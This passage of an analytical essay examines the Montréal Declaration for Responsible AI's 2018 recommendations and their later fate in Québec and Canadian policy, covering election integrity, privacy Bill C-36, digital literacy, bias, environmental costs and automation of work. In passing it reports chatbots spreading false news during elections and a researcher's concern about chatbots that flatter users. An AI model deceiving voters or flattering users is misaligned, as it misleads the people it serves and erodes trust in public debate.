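To protect democracy, the organisers called for a "containment strategy" against malicious social platforms and websites that deceive citizens. They also wanted a strategy against political profiling, the use of personal data to sort and target voters. In June, they had mentioned chatbots that spread false news during elections and a scandal over the political use of internet users' data, presumably the Cambridge Analytica affair.

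Legislators, election authorities, the platforms and political parties would all have to act. The parties have a conflict of interest, because they write the election laws and also benefit from knowing as much as possible about voters.

The recommendation does not define its most difficult terms. A website built to deceive people is an easy case, but false stories also spread on ordinary platforms, often through users who believe them. Someone would have to decide what counts as deception, and a government with that power could use it against its opponents. The recommendation also does not say when profiling becomes manipulation, although parties have long targeted voters by sending different leaflets to different neighbourhoods.

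This recommendation also has the weakest basis in the workshops, because the winter scenarios neglected the subject. Most smart-city tables made democracy a priority, but they were concerned with matters such as access to public space and how to run an intelligent transport system democratically. The closest proposal came from a policing table, which wanted to limit access to people's private conversations on digital platforms. The preliminary declaration already included protection against propaganda, so the recommendation probably owes more to the organisers and their experts than to the winter participants.

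### A non-predatory model of development

In its international recommendation, the report calls for AI development that includes the different regions of the world without abusing low- and middle-income countries. This fits the organisers' earlier warning about "ethics shopping", which leaves people in countries with weaker rules to bear the ethical consequences.

Québec can do little alone to prevent predatory AI development in poorer countries. It could attach conditions to its research grants, and Canada could do the same with development aid or support for exporters, but companies and the governments of the affected countries would also have to take part. The report does not define "predatory". The word could cover taking a country's data without sharing the profits, paying very low wages for labelling data, or hiring away its few AI researchers. These practices need different remedies,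 and a rule strict enough to stop companies from taking data this way might also keep out investment that a poor country wants.

It also matters who decides, and the people the recommendation is meant to protect had little part in the 2018 consultation. The organisers later extended their method in the summer of 2020, when Mila and Algora Lab ran about 50 discussions for UNESCO's consultation on AI, with 611 participants from 54 countries, as the Montréal Declaration reports. Participants worked from a text by a committee of experts, much as those in Québec had worked from the preliminary declaration. This was a real step towards including other regions, but a consultation does not stop a company from moving its work.

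### Voluntary principles and the law in 2026

In the interim report, the organisers argue that public ethics shapes policy and can turn into legislation, regulation, professional codes or audits. They are answering an objection they say ethicists often hear, that it is naive to try to restrain such a profitable industry with ethical principles. Dilhac made the same argument before the parliamentary committee in 2019. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he said that legislation is the job of parliaments, not industry, and that the next task was to turn the principles into industrial standards, including for AI in public administration. He also hoped to hold a consultation across Canada on turning the principles into human rights for a digital society.

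The 2018 report agreed with its critics that voluntary principles were not enough. Many participants thought so too. The great majority wanted to reconcile public and private interests and prevent monopolies, and they proposed more coercive measures for this than for other issues. But the organisers saw that strict laws might hold back fast-growing companies that could make the country richer. People still disagree about whether publishing principles first leads to laws or gives governments a reason to wait.

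The federal record partly supports the critics. In 2022 the government proposed an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have placed duties on companies behind "high-impact" systems, but the bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The government next tried in June 2026, when it presented an AI strategy and several bills within two weeks (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*).

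Neither of the two bills most relevant to AI is a general AI law. Bill C-34 would impose a duty to act responsibly on the companies behind AI chatbots. Two advocates quoted in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (Ridder, 2026) welcome it. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada thinks its effect depends heavily on details still to be worked out, and the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown wants more done about chatbots that flatter their users.

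Bill C-36 would replace PIPEDA, the federal privacy law for the private sector, and is meant to carry out part of the AI strategy, according to *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform* (Gittens, Promislow and colleagues, 2026). It would recognise privacy as a fundamental right (The Canadian Press, *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children's data, right to request deletion*, 2026). *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (Parliament Audit, 2026) reports that the bill also includes rights against automated decision-making, with fines of up to $25 million or 5% of a company's global revenue. *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026) gives lower figures of $10 million and 3%, which probably refer to a separate tier of penalties.

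Bill C-36 was still before Parliament in September. On 23 November 2026, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada appears before Standing Committee on Access to Information* (2026) still described PIPEDA as the federal law in force. Parliament Audit reports that C-36, even if passed, is not expected to take effect until about 2030.

Many of the participants in 2018 asked for independent bodies to oversee AI, and independence is again an issue in the dispute over Bill C-36. The bill would take the power to enforce privacy law against companies from the Privacy Commissioner, who reports to Parliament, and give it to a new Digital Safety Commission, which the cabinet would appoint and which would report to the minister for AI. In *Fix Bill C-36*, the campaign group OpenMedia welcomes the new rights but objects that the same minister is responsible for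 attracting foreign AI investors. It argues that the bill would make privacy enforcement less independent than it is now.

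## Recommendations on digital literacy, inclusion, the environment and work

The other four headline recommendations concern education for the public, training for people who build and use AI, inclusive development, and AI's environmental footprint. None of them is about jobs, although the organisers had named "social transition" as a priority area in June and one workshop table had proposed two public funds worth $12 billion to help people adapt to AI.

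### Digital literacy for the public

Digital literacy is the ability to understand, use and question digital tools. The organisers recommended giving citizens access to education that would help them think critically about technology and take an active part in a digital society.

In one of the education scenarios, an AI called AlterEgo assists Carmen, a primary-school teacher. Her pupils wear electronic bracelets and work on connected tablets, which track their stress, attention and reading speed. AlterEgo recommends exercises for each child and suggests parts of the lesson to drop. Carmen is enthusiastic, partly because she was slow to notice one boy's learning difficulties the year before. Université de Montréal reports that participants at one table asked who would have access to the data and whether a child would have to live with "his profile" throughout school. They wanted digital literacy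 training for professionals, pupils and parents.

Training would help parents ask such questions, but they could do little about the answers unless they also had the right to refuse the bracelet or delete the profile. The recommendation does not connect education with these rights.

The education tables were the least likely to propose training. Four of the nine did so, compared with ten of the eleven smart-city tables, according to the interim report of Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable. Five of the education tables wanted codes of ethics or conduct.

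Those that did propose training wanted teaching degrees to cover working "as a team" with AI, including how to plan lessons around it, and perhaps to lead to a certificate. Teachers were to direct the AI and avoid trusting it blindly. One table suggested accrediting "agents of change" in each school, who would gradually introduce AI. That proposal assumes that AI belongs in the classroom, which not everyone accepted. One participant feared that too much AI equipment would make teachers useless.

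For adults, the organisers looked to public libraries. Québec's libraries were already changing from places that lend books into community spaces with digital training, discussion rooms, tools to borrow and "Fab Labs" (shared workshops). They are free and open to everyone, including people who have left school and have no employer to train them. Abrassart and the library science professor Marie Martel, who both worked on the recommendations, had earlier published a study of how Montréal redesigned some of its libraries with participants' help. Their expertise may partly explain why libraries are so prominent in the project.

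The recommendation sets no budget or curriculum and does not specify whom to reach first. Québec was already acting in schools. Its education ministry's 2019 digital competency framework, which includes critical thinking about technology, carried out a plan from May 2018, before the Declaration's launch.

Most of the more recent evidence concerns federal initiatives. In 2025 the Government of Canada's *Compendium of best practices for a human-centered development and use* listed Skills for Success, a Canadian training programme, among those open to all workers and jobseekers. Canada also launched a national AI literacy initiative for the general public in September 2026, according to *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026). The same paper cites early studies in which AI literacy reduced users' anxiety. That may be welcome, but the organisers asked for people to become better at questioning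 AI, and a course can reduce anxiety without achieving that.

*Conditional Endorsement* (2026) recommends designing AI education programmes first for adults with little or no digital experience. The researchers simulated adults with different levels of digital skill and had them judge Canada's national AI strategy. Free introductory AI education was the only policy that personas with low digital use expected to benefit from more often than those with high use. The 2018 workshops could not have shown this difference, since most participants had post-secondary education. Simulated people are weak evidence about real ones, so someone should test the finding with actual beginners.

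### Ethics in professional training

The organisers also wanted to rethink the education of people who design, develop or use AI, with more investment in ethics and interdisciplinary work. Participants at the health tables had asked whether doctors who constantly relied on AI would keep their expertise and still trust their own judgement when the AI disagreed. Other participants proposed research programmes in philosophy, the social sciences and bioethics. Québec's order of engineers also made recommendations on training in its brief.

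Developers and users need to learn different things. A developer should recognise when a dataset leaves out some of the people a system will be used to assess, while a doctor has to know when to overrule a system's diagnosis. The recommendation covers both in one sentence and does not specify whether the courses should be compulsory or who should teach them, although universities could change their own programmes without a new law.

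The Université de Montréal had begun something similar before the launch. In February 2018 its Faculty of Arts and Sciences created Perspective, an interdisciplinary group of graduate students who were to write reports for policymakers on AI's social effects. The Montréal Declaration website has also invited applications for the second edition of a summer school on responsible AI and human rights. OBVIA and IVADO have worked together on ADOR.IA, a training project, and Université Laval has a project on digital literacy for the ethical use of AI in industry. But optional courses tend to attract people who are already interested, while a compulsory course in a computer science degree would also reach students who are not.

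### Discrimination and different ways of life

The organisers recommended a coherent strategy, using existing institutions, to develop AI inclusively and prevent bias and discrimination. Participants had worried about discrimination and about AI making people more alike.

An AI system can treat groups equally and still reduce diversity. In one recruitment scenario, every job candidate records a video, which an AI analyses in order to remove prejudice from hiring. Suppose it assesses 100 men and 100 women and selects 20 of each. The selection rates are equal, but all 40 successful candidates might have the same confident way of speaking. In another scenario, a human resources department uses AI to make its employees conform to a norm of "good atmosphere at work". The company could apply that norm equally to every ethnic group and still disadvantage people who are quiet or blunt. One participant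 warned that a loss of diversity leads to "extreme standardisation".

In June the organisers had put both concerns under a possible principle of diversity. The final text of the Montréal Declaration puts discrimination under the principle of equity instead. Under the principle of diversity inclusion, AI should not make behaviour and opinions uniform or lock people into a user profile, and the teams developing it should reflect the diversity of society.

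The recommendation is narrower than these principles because it mentions bias and discrimination but not the variety of ways of life. Someone looking only for differences between groups could approve the recruitment system above. The recommendation also does not specify which institutions should lead the strategy or how they should measure bias. Comparing results across ethnic groups requires knowing people's ethnic origin, which some people will reasonably not want to tell a company.

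Participants discussing recruitment in Québec City had suggested letting users correct an AI's biases, as they can edit Wikipedia. This could reveal problems that programmers had missed, but rejected candidates rarely know why an employer turned them down, and the most active contributors might not be the people the system harms. Participants elsewhere proposed rewarding companies that could guarantee their AI did not exclude minorities.

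There is little evidence of a single strategy like the one the organisers recommended. The project's website presents an effort to improve access to AI for people with disabilities as a way of implementing the Declaration. Raso pointed out that the original team had no experts on disability, among other fields. Better access is useful, but people may still face discrimination from systems they can use.

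### AI's environmental footprint

None of the seven values in the preliminary declaration concerned the environment. Some of the scenarios did, but they presented AI as the solution. In one, a system monitors a family's consumption and gives the family a social score based on its carbon footprint. Another is about a green logistics company. Neither summary mentions how much energy the AI itself consumes. Participants raised that issue themselves, along with the burden of data storage. They also asked how to share natural resources fairly and whether AI could save more energy than it used.

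The organisers recommended a joint public and private strategy to make AI compatible with strong environmental sustainability and to help solve the environmental crisis. In *On the Morality of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Bengio and the computer scientist Alexandra Luccioni present the steps on AI's footprint as one way the project went beyond theoretical principles. However, Bengio was judging his own project, and the recommendation contains no target, deadline or method of measurement.

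The Declaration's principle is more detailed, covering emissions over the whole life of the equipment, electronic waste, repair and recycling, and damage to ecosystems from mining. Under it, data centres should aim for the greatest possible energy efficiency. But efficiency alone does not limit consumption. If each task takes half as much energy and people run three times as many tasks, total energy use rises by 50%.

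AI's benefits need the same kind of accounting. An AI that plans shorter delivery routes saves fuel, but the energy used to train and run the system and to make its hardware has to be subtracted from that saving. If cheaper delivery leads people to order more, the saving shrinks further. The carbon score might reduce emissions, but the Declaration also says that AI must not impose a lifestyle on people through oppressive surveillance. The recommendation does not say what to do when an environmental use of AI conflicts with another principle.

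A later statement from Montréal is more specific, calling for digital technologies to minimise waste and reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2050, according to Technology and Society's *The Montreal Statement on Sustainability in the Digital Age*. The statement's own site, Sustainability in the Digital Age, also describes digital tools as powerful levers for decarbonising the economy. The 2050 date makes it possible to judge whether the emissions goal has been met, but the statement cannot force data centres to comply.

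Québec's electricity is almost entirely hydroelectric, so running a data centre there causes fairly low emissions, but it uses power that could heat homes or replace fossil fuels elsewhere. In 2023 Québec changed its law to require a minister's approval for new projects needing five megawatts or more, including large data centres. The law also applies to factories, and is better understood as a way of rationing electricity than as the AI strategy the organisers wanted.

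Federal policy has put more emphasis on building capacity. In October 2025 the Government of Canada (2026) consulted the public on its new AI strategy. The four topics it listed included strengthening the country's own computing infrastructure, but not the energy that infrastructure would use.

### The table on a third of the jobs

The full-day table on work met in Montréal and discussed Zéro Carbone Logistique, an imaginary delivery company with 3,000 employees and a strong social and environmental record. Competitors are undercutting it. A financial audit recommends investing heavily in AI and robots to sort parcels, plan routes, drive electric trucks and handle paperwork. The company could then cut 1,000 jobs, and another 1,000 employees would have to work alongside robots.

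The managers want a "socially responsible restructuring". Nabila, one of the founders, proposes a data-processing business with a large web company, which could employ many of the 1,000. The union representative, Jean-Raymond, objects that such businesses underpay people to label data for 15 hours a day. He prefers a cooperative. The investors want the partnership because it is quicker and safer. Nabila and Jean-Raymond first raised the problem two years earlier and would have liked advice from a public service, but they did not know whom to ask.

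The participants included researchers on work and corporate responsibility and a union employee. In the morning they asked how a company should choose whom to replace and whom to retrain. They also asked whether workers could refuse to share know-how that would be used to automate their jobs, and whether AI's productivity gains could pay for the transition if companies avoided tax.

Their votes were spread almost evenly, so they combined their concerns into three priorities:

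- A few technology giants had too much power, which prevented a fair sharing of the benefits and kept out new companies such as cooperatives.
- Talk of urgency and inevitability was taking the place of informed democratic debate.
- Society had to decide who was responsible for the transition: the company alone, or also the state, the unions and the education system.

In the afternoon the group made more than ten proposals. Its front page, dated 18 February 2020, announces that a permanent committee of several ministries and outside partners is starting four programmes:

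- a digital insurance fund of $2 billion, financed by productivity gains due to AI;
- an agreement with all colleges and universities to update their courses faster;
- support for cooperatives of self-employed workers;
- a literacy fund of $10 billion over five years, based on a new framework of skills.

The insurance fund would support people while they retrained. It was modelled on Québec's parental insurance, which replaces part of a parent's income during leave. If the fund paid $600 a week for 50 weeks, it would spend $30,000 per worker, and $2 billion would cover about 67,000 people. Supporting the logistics company's 1,000 workers would cost $30 million.

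Financing it would be harder. A company that adopts AI may also buy new trucks and reorganise its warehouses in the same year, and nobody can observe how productive it would have been without the AI. A general tax on profits would be simpler, but it would also fall on companies that had replaced no workers. The group would also have had to decide whether workers must prove that they had lost their jobs because of AI.

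The literacy fund is five times as large, at $2 billion a year, or roughly $240 for every person in Québec. The group wanted libraries, schools and workplaces to provide the training, and it counted basic illiteracy as part of the problem. It wrote these figures for an imaginary newspaper rather than a costed budget, but they show that it considered education a major public expense.

The organisers praise the group's "institutional creativity", but some of it was already in the scenario, which mentions a cooperative and ends with two people looking for a public service that does not exist. The group then proposed cooperatives and a public committee. The insurance fund draws less on the scenario and is probably the most original of the four programmes. It also deals most directly with the worker's immediate problem of how to live while learning another job.

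### Work after the launch

The Declaration itself addresses work. Its preamble warns that AI can disrupt the job market, and its principle of equity calls for acceptable working conditions at every stage of AI's production, including data processing. Another clause says that AI should not replace people in duties that require good human relationships. The project also had the expertise to go further, since the experts it consulted included the director and the scientific coordinator of a research centre on globalisation and work. The Montréal Declaration's *AI Retreat with the Syndicat de la fonction publique et parapublique* reports that Abrassart and the computer scientist Simon Lacoste-Julien gave talks at the union retreat in October 2018.

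By December, however, social transition was no longer among the main themes. The Declaration's preface, reproduced in Sharing4Good's *Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*, lists four themes for the recommendations: algorithmic governance, digital literacy, digital inclusion of diversity and ecological sustainability. Neither the preface nor Dilhac's testimony on openparliament.ca shows whether any of the 35 recommendations concerns jobs or the digital economy. Retraining might come under digital literacy, but it would not replace the income of people who lose their jobs.

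According to the technical university EPFL (2025), the 40 participants in a Swiss citizens' assembly made 20 final proposals in 2025 on five issues, including work, where they proposed support for people changing careers. They wrote the proposals themselves, whereas in Montréal expert committees turned the workshop results into recommendations. This extra step may have made it easier for work to drop out of the Montréal recommendations, although the omission could also be because only five of the 45 workshop tables discussed work.

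In a March 2020 brief, the Québec union federation FTQ (2020) accepted that a digital transition was under way but was cautious about its scale. It pointed out that the share of self-employed and non-standard work had fallen, and thought it was still hard to predict whether jobs would disappear on a large scale. This caution is useful when reading the logistics scenario, which assumes, rather than forecasts, the loss of a third of the jobs.

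The provincial government later held a consultation on digital change in workplaces. The public service union SFPQ (2025), which has about 43,000 members, sent the labour minister a brief in January 2025. OBVIA's experts also contributed *Consultation sur la transformation des milieux de travail par le numérique* (Lévesque, Garneau and colleagues, 2025). One of them, Lyse Langlois, had helped to write the Declaration.

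By 2026 the unions were asking for more information as well as protection. After OBVIA published a report on AI at work, a group of Québec unions called for stricter oversight, training and a say for workers in how employers introduce AI (APTS, *OBVIA report on AI in the workplace*, 6 May 2026). The version of the statement published by the nurses' federation FIQ adds that too many workers do not know whether AI affects their work or the decisions made about them. These workers would have trouble using even a generous insurance fund, because they might not learn about the automation until they lost their jobs.
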